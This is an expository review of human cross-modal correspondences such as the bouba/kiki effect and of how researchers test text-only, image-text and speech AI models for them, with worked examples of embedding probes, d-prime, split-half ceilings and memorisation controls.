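# Human-like cross-modal correspondences in text-only and multimodal AI models

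## What cross-modal correspondences are and how people show them

A cross-modal correspondence is a match that many people make between features of different senses, such as a high pitch and a bright colour. In the best-known example, most people who hear the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" while looking at a rounded shape and a spiky one pick the rounded shape for "bouba". Psychologists have found similar matches between colours and moods, between tastes and shapes, and between the pitch of a sound and the size of the object that makes it.

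AI researchers now use the same questions to test language models and models that process images or speech. If a model trained only on text, which has never heard a word or seen a shape, gives the usual human answer, written language must contain enough of the pattern for the model to learn it. If only models with access to images or sound give that answer, the pattern may depend on something closer to perception. Either result is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the human effect is and what might produce it.

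### The definition and its boundaries

Spence and Di Stefano (2026), in *Aligning sensations*, define correspondences as often surprising but widely shared associations between features or dimensions of experience in different senses. Their definition includes imagined features, so a study of language models can use the word "yellow" in place of a yellow patch. Correspondences also tend to be relative. People match the higher of two tones with the brighter of two patches, rather than matching each tone with a fixed brightness.

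Synaesthesia is a rare condition in which one stimulus sets off an additional experience, such as seeing colours on hearing music. The pairings differ between synaesthetes and are absolute, so a particular note has a particular colour. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From multisensory integration to synaesthesia*, would reserve the term for pairings that are consistent, automatic, vivid and durable and that interfere with behaviour. The letter A is a hard case because, as Spence and Di Stefano note, it is very often red for synaesthetes and for everyone else, just as O is typically white. A pairing that one person experiences vividly can therefore be only a shared hunch for someone else. Some psychologists have called correspondences a "weak" synaesthesia. *Searching for perceptual similarity within, and between, the (chemical) senses* reports this label and the main objection to it,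 that correspondences are not specific to individuals.

Metaphors also cross the senses, as in sharp-tasting cheese and loud red trousers, two examples from *Sensory translation between audition and vision*. A metaphor is a habit of a language, whereas a correspondence shows up in what people choose when they see, hear or imagine the things themselves. The two are hard to separate for pitch. English speakers call tones high and low, so a listener who matches a high tone to a high position on a screen may just be following the word. Speakers of some other languages describe the same difference as one of thickness. Yet Spence (2022), in *Exploring Group Differences in the Crossmodal Correspondences*, expects the match between pitch and height to be universal, which would be unlikely if the English words caused it.

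Onomatopoeia imitates sound with sound, as "hiss" does. Even so, it is partly conventional, since a rooster's call is "cock-a-doodle-doo" in English and "kikeriki" in German. *Forms, Mechanisms, and Roles of Iconicity in Spoken Language* (Barker and Bozic, 2024) discusses a harder case from Khmu, a language of northern Laos. Khmu speakers can say *crúut-crúut* for a buffalo drinking noisily, *cróot-cróot* for a human and *críit-críit* for a smaller animal. The words imitate a noise, but the vowel changes with the size of the drinker, which is visible.

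In tests of AI, cross-modal correspondences are hardest to separate from ordinary knowledge of objects. People know that lemons are yellow and sour, and that dogs bark, because they have encountered those properties together. Other cases are harder to classify. Spence describes a survey in which more than 5,000 people judged which of six coloured drinks looked sweetest. The dark red drink came first on every continent, with 44% of the choices. People may link red with sweetness in general, or they may have a particular drink in mind, and the survey cannot separate the two. The problem is worse for a text-only model, because written language contains many plain statements about lemons and cola.

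### From Uznadze to "bouba" and "kiki"

The Georgian psychologist Dimitri Uznadze published the first experiment of this kind in 1924. He showed ten people six drawings and had them choose a name for each from a list of 42 nonsense words. For one drawing, 45% of the choices were the same word, and for three others, 40% were. In 1929, the German-American psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reduced the task to two shapes and two words, "baluba" and "takete". He replaced "baluba" with "maluma" in a later edition of his book.

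The American linguist Edward Sapir did the same for size, also in 1929. He told people that "mil" and "mal" both meant "table" and asked which was the larger table. Between 75% and 96% of responses favoured "mal", according to Barker and Bozic. Words like these, called pseudowords, have no dictionary meaning, so only their form can guide the answer. Sound symbolism is a non-arbitrary link between a word's sounds and its meaning.

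V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard introduced "bouba" and "kiki" in 2001 and reported that 95% of people match them in the expected way. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still gives a figure of roughly 95% in its introduction, but Barker and Bozic point out that Ramachandran and Hubbard supplied no data for it.

The usual design also contributes to high rates of congruent responses, meaning answers in the direction most people give. According to *What does Kiki look like?* (2024), most experiments show a jagged and a curved image side by side and offer two labels at once. A participant who feels sure about one word then gets the other by elimination. In one earlier experiment, the share of congruent responses dropped from 80% to 60% when the images appeared one after the other.

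### The effect in 25 languages

*The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems* (Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest test so far. It analyses online survey answers from 917 speakers of 25 languages from nine language families. Participants saw one rounded and one spiky shape, heard a recording of a phonetician saying either "bouba" or "kiki", and chose the shape that corresponded to the sound. They then did the same for the other word, and could choose the same shape both times.

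Ćwiek and colleagues counted a participant as showing the effect only if both answers were congruent, so somebody who picked the rounded shape both times counted as a failure. Someone guessing independently each time would meet this criterion a quarter of the time, but they compared their results with 50% to allow for participants who let the first answer decide the second.

On this measure, the estimated rate across languages was 72%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) from 56% to 82%. All 21 Swedish speakers passed, but only 36% of the 33 Romanian speakers did. The rate was reliably above 50% in 17 of the 25 languages. It was below 50% in Romanian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese, though in each case the range of uncertainty included chance level. Ćwiek and colleagues suggest that the Romanian result may reflect the word *bubă*, a child's word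 for a wound, because thoughts of pain may interfere with the association with roundness.

Counting only first answers, people reliably matched "bouba" with the round shape in 22 languages, but "kiki" with the spiky shape in only 11. This may be because "bouba" has a voiced lip consonant, a rounded vowel and unbroken voicing, all of which suggest roundness, while "kiki" mixes voiced vowels with voiceless consonants. People may also prefer curves, which would raise the score for "bouba" and lower it for "kiki" without any link between sound and shape.

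Tsai and colleagues, who reuse these recordings to test speech models, report the human rates separately for each word. English listeners gave the congruent answer at a rate of .88 for both words, and Japanese listeners at .89 for "bouba" and .95 for "kiki". Mandarin listeners' rates were .52 and .54, where guessing would give .50. These single-word rates differ from the stricter score, which requires a participant to get both words right. With rates of .88 for each word, anywhere from 76% to 88% of participants could have got both right, and with rates of .52 and .54, at most 52% could have.

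Mandarin speakers do show sound symbolism when tested with other materials, and the rate of .52 came from a sample of 49 people, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, played pairs of synthesised pseudowords that differed in one letter and asked listeners which word better fitted a description such as "sinking" or "piercing". Mandarin speakers chose the predicted word 76.7% of the time on selected pairs and 69.1% on contrasts drawn at random. Most of Zhao's questions were not about shape, but Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *When "Bouba" equals "Kiki"*, tested shapes directly, using wavy outlines drawn around a circle. In both Taiwan and the United States, people were more likely to choose "Kiki" when the waves were more numerous, deeper or sharper. The Americans gave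 more weight to depth and the Taiwanese to sharpness.

So the right human score to compare a model with depends on the language, the words and the scoring rule, and 95% is the wrong benchmark in almost all cases.

### Where the human effect might come from

Spence sorts correspondences into four kinds by their origin: structural (the nervous system codes two features in similar ways), statistical (the features occur together in the environment), lexical (the same word describes both) and emotional (both evoke the same feeling). For speech sounds, researchers also propose mouth movements and letter shapes as origins. More than one of these explanations can be true, and different correspondences may well have different origins. Each explanation leads to different expectations about a system that has learned only from text.

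**Regularities in the environment.** Large objects make lower sounds than small ones, and people may learn the link between pitch and size from that. Fort and Schwartz (2022), in *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma*, extend the idea to shape. They use Mark Kac's result that, for a drumhead of fixed area, a shorter rim means lower resonant frequencies. A circle has the shortest rim, so a round object should sound lower than a spiky one of the same size when something hits it. It should also sound smoother when it rolls, because it does not bump.

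Fort and Schwartz turned this into two measurements of a recorded word. "Balance" is the sound energy below a boundary frequency minus the energy above it, with the boundary between 800 and 1,800 Hz. "Continuity" is the logarithm of the lowest energy in the word divided by the highest, so a word with silent gaps scores low. Across ten earlier experiments, with 394 participants and 1,086 recordings, the measurements explained on average 60% of the variance in how round people found the sounds (range 26% to 94%). Fort and Schwartz chose the best-fitting boundary for each experiment, which inflates the average slightly.

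In new experiments, listeners could tell from the sound alone whether someone had tapped a round or a pointed plastic toy, and whether a smooth or a spiked ball was rolling. A weakness of the toy experiment is that the experimenters struck the round toys on the base and the pointed ones on the tip, so the part that touched the surface differed as well as the shape. If people use the same cues when they match words to shapes, "bouba" is close to an onomatopoeia for a round object, but their ability to use the cues for objects does not prove that they use them for words.

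Text contains no such noises, so a text-only model could learn the regularity only indirectly, through vocabulary that speakers have shaped over generations. Ćwiek and colleagues cite evidence that English nouns for round things, such as "balloon" and "hoop", contain more rounded vowels and lip consonants than nouns for spiky things, such as "cactus". If this explanation is right, the effect should be weak in a model trained only on text and stronger in one that has learned from sights and sounds together.

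Sound symbolism may come from how the mouth moves to make each sound. The lips are round for the "ou" of "bouba", and Ramachandran and Hubbard pointed to the sharp movement of the tongue against the palate in "kiki". Zhao cites work in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people show sound symbolism but lose it when the experimenter restrains their lips and tongue. The review *The size and shape of sound* argues instead that resemblances in the sound alone are often enough to explain it.

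If these correspondences came only from the body, a text-only model, which has no mouth, would have no basis for them. However, spelling can carry traces of pronunciation. Zhao had three language models rate written pseudowords. The models rated consonants such as *m* and *l*, which let the voice flow, as rounder, and people's choices showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.64 in both cases. A model's answers can thus match facts about articulation without the model articulating anything, so such a pattern is poor evidence for the role of the mouth.

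**A common code for magnitude.** People may match loud sounds with bright lights because the brain registers the strength of both in the same way. Spence expects correspondences of this kind to be universal. The idea suits features that have an obvious "more" and "less", but it is unclear how it would explain matches involving round and spiky shapes. A text-only model receives no sound or light, but it could still learn that "loud", "bright" and "huge" all go with words like "intense". A good test would therefore need a stimulus whose name does not reveal its intensity.

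One explanation for cross-modal correspondences is shared words. If people match high tones with high places because both are called "high", a text-only model should do as well as people do, and its answers should change with the language it was trained on. This explanation is the most favourable to learning from text. Clusters of similar words may also play a part. Weisberg, in *How the takete got its spikes*, lists "glow", "glisten", "gleam" and "glitter", which all relate to shining, although nothing about *gl* is bright in itself. Exposure to enough such words could make an invented word like "glafe" seem bright to a person or a model. Barker and Bozic caution that the clusters may be a result of sound symbolism rather than its cause.

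Some correspondences may come from shared emotion. For example, people match a piece of music to a painting when both have the same mood. Spence and Di Stefano discuss the old idea that a trumpet sounds scarlet, which goes back to the philosopher John Locke, and suggest that the sound and the colour may go together because both are arousing. They also quote another explanation, that trumpet calls remind people of soldiers on parade in scarlet uniforms. Spence expects emotional correspondences to vary between cultures more than those with a physical basis. Writers often describe colours, sounds and surfaces in emotional terms, so a model could match two of them through the feelings that text attaches to each, without perceiving either.

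**Letter shapes.** The letters of "bouba" are rounder than those of "kiki", and literate people may think of the spelling even when they only hear the word. Ćwiek and colleagues describe an experiment that varied sound and letter shape separately. The angularity of the letters mattered for both written and spoken words, while the sounds mattered only for spoken ones. Letter shape had little apparent effect in their own survey. Speakers of languages in the Roman alphabet passed the test more often than others (75% against 63%), but the difference was not reliable. A side study asked people how well the written forms in nine other scripts suited the two shapes, and the answers did not predict how speakers of languages written in those scripts responded to the sounds. The survey cannot rule out an influence of letters, because only 55 participants knew no language with Roman script, and even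 they, as internet users, will have seen it.

A text-only model receives text as numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, so it can learn about the curve of a *b* only from sentences about the letter. Letter shapes could matter more for a model that processes images containing writing.

A model that gives the right answer for "bouba" and "kiki" may have learned it from text about these words, a source that Köhler's readers did not have. Psychologists have written about the two words for decades, and their texts are on the web. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) lists captions about the effect from LAION, a large collection of web images with their descriptions, including one that names Köhler and the year 1929.

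### The models and how to read their associations

The studies of AI models compare four kinds of system, classified by what they were trained on. A text-only model is a language model trained only on text. An image-text model has learned from pictures paired with captions. The standard example is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, and chat models that accept images also belong here. A speech model, such as Kimi-Audio, is a language model that takes recorded sound as input. An omni model, such as Qwen3-Omni, takes both sound and images. GPT-4o, one of the models in Zhao's study, was trained on pictures and sound, so it does not count as a text-only model even when the question is typed.

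There are two ways to find out what such a model associates with "bouba". One is to ask it. The other is to look at its embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word, image or sound, and training adjusts these numbers so that items the model treats as similar get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Three are enough to show the principle. Suppose a model has these invented embeddings:

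- the word "bouba": (2, 1, 0)
- a picture of a rounded shape: (4, 2, 1)
- a picture of a spiky shape: (0, 1, 3)

Cosine similarity measures how far two lists point in the same direction. One multiplies the numbers position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

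For "bouba" and the rounded shape, the products add up to 8 + 2 + 0 = 10. The lengths are √5 and √21, and dividing 10 by their product gives about 0.98. For "bouba" and the spiky shape, the products add up to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, the lengths are √5 and √10, and the result is about 0.14. The measure runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the result, because the measure depends only on direction.

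In this example the model places "bouba" closer to the rounded shape, which is the congruent response. The comparison between the two similarities matters more than either value alone, because many models give fairly high similarities to almost any pair. The comparison also requires words and pictures to share one embedding space, as they do in CLIP, which is trained to move each picture towards its own caption and away from other captions. A text-only model has no embedding for a picture, so researchers compare "bouba" with the words "round" and "spiky" instead.

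## What counts as a model having a correspondence

Researchers say that a model "has the bouba-kiki effect" to describe at least three different findings, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. For example, a model's embedding of "bouba" might lie closer to "round" than to "spiky" without the model having the effect in every sense.

### Three claims

The weakest claim is that a model can report what people answer. A language model trained on psychology articles can state that most people choose the rounded shape for "bouba", even if its embedding of "bouba" is no closer to "round" than to "spiky". People can also report effects they do not share. A Romanian speaker who picks the spiky shape for "bouba" can read the 25-language survey and report that Swedish speakers choose the rounded one. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision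 and Language Models*, distinguish learning about an effect from having the preference.

A stronger claim is that the model's representations link the two features, so that "bouba" and roundness lie close together even when nobody mentions the experiment. Such a link can come from spelling rather than sound. Suppose a text-only model has learned that the letter *k* is common in words for sharp things. It will place "kiki" near "spiky", as people do, but it will also place "knoma" nearer to "spiky" than "noma" is, although an English speaker would pronounce the two the same. *Kiki or Bouba?* leaves open whether the models it tests have memorised associations between letters and shapes or have learned something about the sounds.

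The strongest claim is that the model matches new stimuli using the same features that people use. Testing this requires knowing what those features are. Knoeferle, Li and colleagues (2017), in *What drives sound symbolism?*, had people judge the size or shape suggested by short speech sounds. Size judgments depended on the vowel's duration and its two lowest formants, which are frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify. Shape judgments depended on a different set of cues. A model that judged both size and shape from one general impression of softness could therefore agree with people quite often without using the features people use.

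A system doesn't have to meet the claims in this order. Ćwiek and colleagues cite several studies in which children too young to read show the effect, and those children could not have reported what psychologists had found.

### What each measure can prove

In a forced choice, the model picks one of two answers. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, 2025) gave models a word with two numbered options, such as "exciting" and "calming", and asked for only the number. The format is close to the human task, so model and human rates are easy to compare. But a congruent answer fits all three claims, including the one about stored facts, and a preference for one of the options can also produce it.

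A graded rating gives more detail than a forced choice. Tsai and colleagues had speech models rate 536 recorded pseudowords from 1 to 7, once for how rounded they sounded and once for how pointed, because people's two ratings of a pseudoword are only weakly opposed. The combined score is (rounded + (8 − pointed)) / 2, so a word with 6 for rounded and 3 for pointed gets 5.5. They then correlated the models' scores with people's. Adding a point to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a general preference for high ratings distorts this result less than a response bias would distort a forced choice. Although a high correlation would not show which features the model used, it would show that the model orders hundreds of words roughly as people do, which it could not do from a stored fact about two words.

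An embedding probe looks for a correspondence in the model's embeddings, without asking the model a question. *Kiki or Bouba?* adds up the embeddings of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and subtracts those of ten adjectives such as "round". The result is a direction in the embedding space, and a pseudoword's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that direction. The study summarises the scores by the AUC, which is the probability that a random pseudoword built from "sharp" letters scores higher than a random one built from "round" letters. Chance is .50, and CLIP reached .77. This is evidence of a link between the form of a word and the meaning of the adjectives, but not yet of a link to pictures, because the pseudowords and adjectives are both text, and the best of four text-only models reached .76.

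The probe also shows that two words are too few to test for a correspondence. When the experimenters reworded the phrase around the pseudoword, CLIP's AUC over 648 pseudowords stayed between .75 and .84, but the percentile-rank gap between "kiki" and "bouba" ranged from 67 points in the expected direction to 35 points in the opposite one.

In image-word matching, the model receives an image, and researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to a list of words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues included ordinary adjectives as a check. Two versions of CLIP matched these to rounded and spiky shapes with roughly 80% success, but matched pseudowords at about chance level. Yet their embeddings separated rounded pictures from spiky ones, and "round" pseudowords from "sharp" ones, so a model can evidently sort both words and pictures without connecting the two. The result can also depend on how researchers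 summarise the probabilities. In *What does Kiki look like?*, CLIP showed the bouba-kiki effect for single syllables when the analysis counted only the most probable syllable, but not when it used the probabilities of all the syllables.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of items as alike or unlike. Suppose people give four words these roundness scores: "bouba" 7, "maluma" 6, "takete" 3 and "kiki" 1. The four words form six pairs, with these differences:

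- "bouba" and "maluma": 1
- "takete" and "kiki": 2
- "maluma" and "takete": 3
- "bouba" and "takete": 4
- "maluma" and "kiki": 5
- "bouba" and "kiki": 6

Researchers make the same list for the model and compute the rank correlation between the two. With 536 words there are 143,380 pairs, which are not independent because each word appears in 535 of them. Tsai and colleagues therefore shuffled the words 10,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce.

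This version of RSA cannot detect a reversed scale. A model that scored the four words 1, 2, 5 and 7 would produce the same six differences and a perfect correlation, while rating "kiki" the roundest word. RSA should therefore be used alongside an ordinary correlation. However, RSA can compare things that have no common unit, such as judgments and acoustic measurements. In people's judgments, the dissimilarities between pseudowords correlated more strongly with spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies (.431), than with any of nine other acoustic properties (at most .229). Repeating the comparison with a model's ratings shows whether they follow the same cue, which bears directly on the strongest claim. But acoustic properties tend to vary together, so changing one property of a recording while holding the others constant would be a better test.

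An attention map estimates which parts of an input contributed to a model's output. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which does this for regions of an image. They put a rounded and a spiky shape side by side in one picture and measured which half contributed more to the match with a given word. A map can show that the expected shape contributed more, but not whether this was because of its curves or spikes or something else about it.

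One version of CLIP favoured the rounded half even for adjectives like "sharp", so its failure with pseudowords is weak evidence about sound symbolism. The other version was reliable with the adjectives but at chance with the pseudowords, so its failure is much more informative.

### Why both words must count

A model that answers "rounded" to everything always gets "bouba" right, so it scores 100% if researchers score only that word, where guessing would get 50%. It scores zero under the stricter rule of Ćwiek and colleagues, which requires both words to be right.

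More generally, suppose a model answers "rounded" with probability *p* whatever the word. It gets both words right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, when *p* = 0.5. A preference unrelated to the word can therefore only lower the joint score. This assumes that the two answers are independent, which is reasonable if each question is in a fresh prompt but not if both are in the same one.

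One of the speech models shows how much this matters. Tsai and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o-4.5, an omni model, recordings of the two words and asked whether each sounded rounded or pointed. Averaged over ten prompt languages, the rates were:

| Recording | Answer "rounded" | Answer "pointed" |
|---|---|---|
| "bouba" | .90 | .10 |
| "kiki" | .84 | .16 |

The model shows a response bias, a preference for one answer whatever the stimulus. It gave almost the same answer for "kiki" as for "bouba", so its .90 for "bouba" does not show a human-like correspondence, even though it is close to the English listeners' .88.

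Psychologists separate such a bias from real discrimination with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It compares the rate of "rounded" answers for "bouba" (H) with the rate of "rounded" answers for "kiki" (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, z(.90) = 1.28 and z(.84) = 0.99, so d′ is about 0.29. A model that could not tell the words apart would have a d′ of 0. English listeners, with .88 right for each word, have a d′ of z(.88) − z(.12) = 2.35, although they chose between shapes rather than labels.

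If the model's answers are independent, it gets both words right with probability .90 × .16 = .14, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This does not mean that it links the words to the wrong shapes, because d′ is slightly above zero. A model with the same d′ and no bias would get each word right about 56% of the time and both about 31% of the time. A strong bias can produce a low joint score even when the model has weak sensitivity, so both numbers are worth reporting.

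GPT-4o had a similar bias when researchers asked it to name shapes in *What does Kiki look like?*. It could build each name from syllables that people associate with curved or jagged shapes, and it chose "nohmoh" for 13 of 17 curved shapes and 12 of 16 jagged ones.

**Order effects.** A model may also prefer a position in the list of options. Qwen3-Omni answered "rounded" on .89 of trials when that option came first and on .45 when it came second. Suppose, for simplicity, that it ignored the recording completely. Its apparent success would then depend on how the experimenter had arranged the options:

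| Arrangement | "bouba" congruent | "kiki" congruent | Both | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rounded" always first | .89 | .11 | .10 | 0 |
| Congruent answer always first | .89 | .55 | .49 | 1.35 |
| Each order on half the trials | .67 | .33 | .22 | 0 |

If "rounded" is always listed first, the result looks like MiniCPM-o-4.5's response bias. If the congruent answer is always listed first, the model gets both words right almost twice as often as chance predicts and has a respectable d′, without using the sound. Only varying the order, as Tsai and colleagues did, protects against this, since joint scoring and d′ do not.

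Averaging over the two orders can also hide a position bias. When Gemma4-E4B had to match the recordings to shapes, it chose the first-listed shape on every trial, so its congruent rate was about .50, as it would be with random guessing. Researchers can distinguish position bias from guessing by also reporting the results for each order.

### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly about how round a word sounds, so no model can be expected to agree perfectly with their average. The human ceiling is the highest agreement possible given this disagreement. Researchers usually estimate it by splitting the raters at random into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings.

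Suppose twenty people rate four words. One group of ten gives average scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the other gives 5, 6, 2 and 3. Both sets have a mean of 4, so the deviations from the mean are 2, 1, −1, −2 and 1, 2, −2, −1. Multiplying the two deviations for each word and adding the products gives 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each group, so the correlation between the groups is 8 / √(10 × 10) = .80.

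This figure is too low, because an average of ten people is noisier than the average of all twenty, with which the researchers will compare the model. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference:

r(full) = 2 × r(half) / (1 + r(half))

Here it gives 1.60 / 1.80 = .89.

Tsai and colleagues calculated a ceiling of .843 for the roundness of their pseudowords, which means that the two halves of their raters correlated at about .73. The ceiling is the expected correlation between their raters' average and the average of another, equally large group of people. They describe it as the highest correlation a model could reach, but a model whose ratings matched the true average exactly could reach the square root of .843, about .92.

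The ceiling can be low even when people show a clear effect. For the RSA on the same pseudowords it was .377, so a model with a correlation of .10 would have reached about a quarter of what was possible. Some studies report R², the square of the correlation, and on that scale a ceiling of .843 becomes .71. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. On the text experiments, human split-half reliability was an R² of .93 and the best model reached .59. Without the human figure, a reader could not tell whether the model's .59 reflected its own limits or disagreement among people.

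### Memorised knowledge of the experiment

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment may repeat the published result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) measured how much such knowledge can matter in other classic experiments, including Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others agree on a wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but followed it on 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes stating the correct length before giving the group's answer. Bose notes that the name may have worked as an instruction to conform, so recognition of the experiment is only one possible explanation.

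A researcher can leave Asch's name out of the prompt, but any test of "bouba" and "kiki" has to include those words, which identify the experiment as clearly as a title would. Gemini3.5-Flash matched both words to the expected shapes without error, but its ratings of the 536 less famous pseudowords correlated with people's at only .392. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the famous pair.

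New pseudowords are the most common control. Jeong and colleagues combined 15 consonants and four vowels into two-syllable words, giving 3,600 possibilities. They removed those that appeared in pronunciation dictionaries and those that their speech software mispronounced, leaving 2,930. A model is unlikely to have stored answers for these words. It may still have learned a rule from articles about sound symbolism, which state that *m* and *l* sound round and that *k* and *t* sound sharp.

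Bose found a result that fits this worry in a test of whether choices change when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect with an invented scenario (0.79) than with the textbook one (0.62). The model cannot simply have been repeating the textbook figure, but it may have followed a general pattern for how such experiments turn out. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

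Jeong and colleagues made their answer key by calculating each pseudoword's expected meaning from published scores for classes of speech sounds, rather than by collecting ratings for each word. A model that had learned those scores would do well even if people disagreed about the particular words. Human ratings of every word, as in the set that Tsai and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

Invented words can also resemble real ones. *Kiki or Bouba?* gives the example of "donudo", which a model could call round just because it resembles "doughnut". Words invented by models raise the same doubt. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people guessed the meanings of pseudowords made up by GPT-4 more accurately than those of words from distant natural languages. GPT-4 had no published answer to repeat, but some of its words may have been easy to guess because they sound like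 familiar ones.

**Searching the training data** can show whether it includes the experiment, but this is possible only if the developer has published the data, and most leading models' developers have not. The result also depends on the search terms. The search in *Kiki or Bouba?* covered captions containing both "kiki" and "bouba", so it would have missed a caption that mentioned only "maluma" and "takete".

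*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) suggests that searching for online copies of test questions can miss a lot of contamination. For the science and technology questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, such a search gave a contamination rate of 18.1%, while a test of what models had stored gave 55.9%. The two methods measure different things, but the gap is large enough that finding no copies online is only weak evidence that a test is fair.

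**Stimuli made after training** rule out exact copies in the training data. New shapes are easy to produce. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, for example, used pairs made by scattering points in a circle and joining them with either curves or straight lines. But new shapes don't help much if the words are still "bouba" and "kiki", and even with new words, a model can still apply the general rule if it learned it in training. The protection is also temporary, because later models may be trained on the published stimuli.

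Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorised a result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave a model a study's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked it for the size of the effect. They flagged the study as possibly memorised if the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. This test would miss much of the relevant knowledge about "bouba" and "kiki", because a model can give the expected answer in a forced choice if it has learned only the direction of the effect, not its size.

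Researchers can also change the question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, for example by asking which shape is the worse match for "bouba". In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on the results of psychology experiments. If a model still chose the rounded shape as the worse match, that would suggest a memorised answer. Choosing the angular shape would be less informative, because a model that has memorised the usual answer can also work out its opposite.

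## Sound and shape in models trained on images and captions

An image-text model such as CLIP connects written words with pictures, so researchers can test it on nearly the same task Köhler gave people, choosing a name for a shape. One team found strong evidence of the bouba-kiki effect in CLIP, and another found almost none. The results differ partly because the teams made different comparisons, and the positive result for CLIP involves no pictures.

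### A direction from "round" to "sharp"

Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor published the positive result in *Kiki or Bouba?*. They used 648 pseudowords rather than two famous words, building them from letters whose sounds people had linked with sharp or round shapes in earlier experiments. The "sharp" words use the consonants *p, t, k, s, h* and *x* with the vowels *e* and *i*. The "round" words use *b, d, g, m, n* and *l* with *o* and *u*. Both kinds can also use *a*. Every word has three syllables, and the last repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels make 18 syllables, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 words of each kind.

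They put each pseudoword into a phrase, such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object", and CLIP's text encoder (the part that processes words) turned the phrase into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They did the same for 20 adjectives: ten sharp ones, such as "spiky", "jagged" and "angular", and ten round ones, such as "circular", "plump" and "smooth". After scaling every embedding to length 1, they added up the sharp adjectives (s) and subtracted the round ones (r):

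d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀)

The subtraction cancels most of what the 20 phrases have in common, such as being about a 3D rendering, and leaves a direction that runs from "round" to "sharp". The geometric score of a pseudoword with embedding w is its cosine similarity to this direction:

γ(w) = (w · d) / (|w| × |d|)

The dot means the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In an example with invented numbers and one adjective of each kind, "spiky" is at (0.80, 0.60) and "round" is at (0.60, 0.80), so d is (0.20, −0.20). A "kitaki" at (0.76, 0.65) scores about 0.08, and a "bodubo" at (0.65, 0.76) scores about −0.08. All four embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and the score depends on the small differences between them.

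The phonetic score turns the procedure round. It adds up the embeddings of the 324 sharp pseudowords (k), subtracts those of the 324 round ones (b), and measures how far a real adjective with embedding a points in the resulting direction:

p = (k₁ + … + k₃₂₄) − (b₁ + … + b₃₂₄)

φ(a) = (a · p) / (|a| × |p|)

CLIP's geometric scores gave the AUC of .77 mentioned earlier, and the phonetic scores gave .98. With ten adjectives of each kind, the latter means that 98 of the 100 possible pairs were in the expected order. The phonetic AUC is higher partly because summing over hundreds of pseudowords smooths out the peculiarities of single words, which remain in the geometric scores.

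Training on pictures may have shaped CLIP's text encoder, but the geometric score cannot show that it did, because the score compares text only with text and one text-only encoder scored almost as well.

A ranking of real words in the same paper suggests that spelling plays a large part. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked about 5,500 English nouns by phonetic score. With CLIP, the nouns at the sharp end included "shears", but also "prefix", "talkativeness", "asker" and "task". The last four are full of the letters that define the sharp pseudowords, though they don't name pointed things. The nouns at the round end included "gumdrop" and "doughboy", along with "loudmouth" and "lord".

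Changing one noun in the surrounding phrase can reverse whether "kiki" or "bouba" comes out sharper. "Kiki" came out 35 percentile points sharper than "bouba" when the phrase contained "thing", but 35 points less sharp when it contained "item".

### From words to pictures

Stable Diffusion provides stronger evidence of a link to shape. It is an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used it to make 50 pictures for each pseudoword. They converted the pictures into embeddings with CLIP's image encoder, then used the average of the 50 in place of the pseudoword's text embedding in the formulas above. The geometric AUC was .74 and the phonetic AUC was .97. "Kiki" and "bouba" were 80 percentile points apart.

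This time the ranking of nouns fits the shapes of the things they name. The sharp end included "shard", "kite", "hexagon" and "protractor", and the round end included "butterball", "yolk" and "turnip". Because pictures linked the pseudowords to the nouns, shared letters can't easily explain the order.

The shapes Stable Diffusion drew may still have come from language. Its text encoder comes from the same version of CLIP. If that encoder places "bodubo" slightly closer to "plump" than to "jagged", the generator will draw something slightly plumper, even without a separate link between the letters and the shape. The experimenters also used a guidance scale of 9, which gives the text more influence over the image and may have amplified this tendency.

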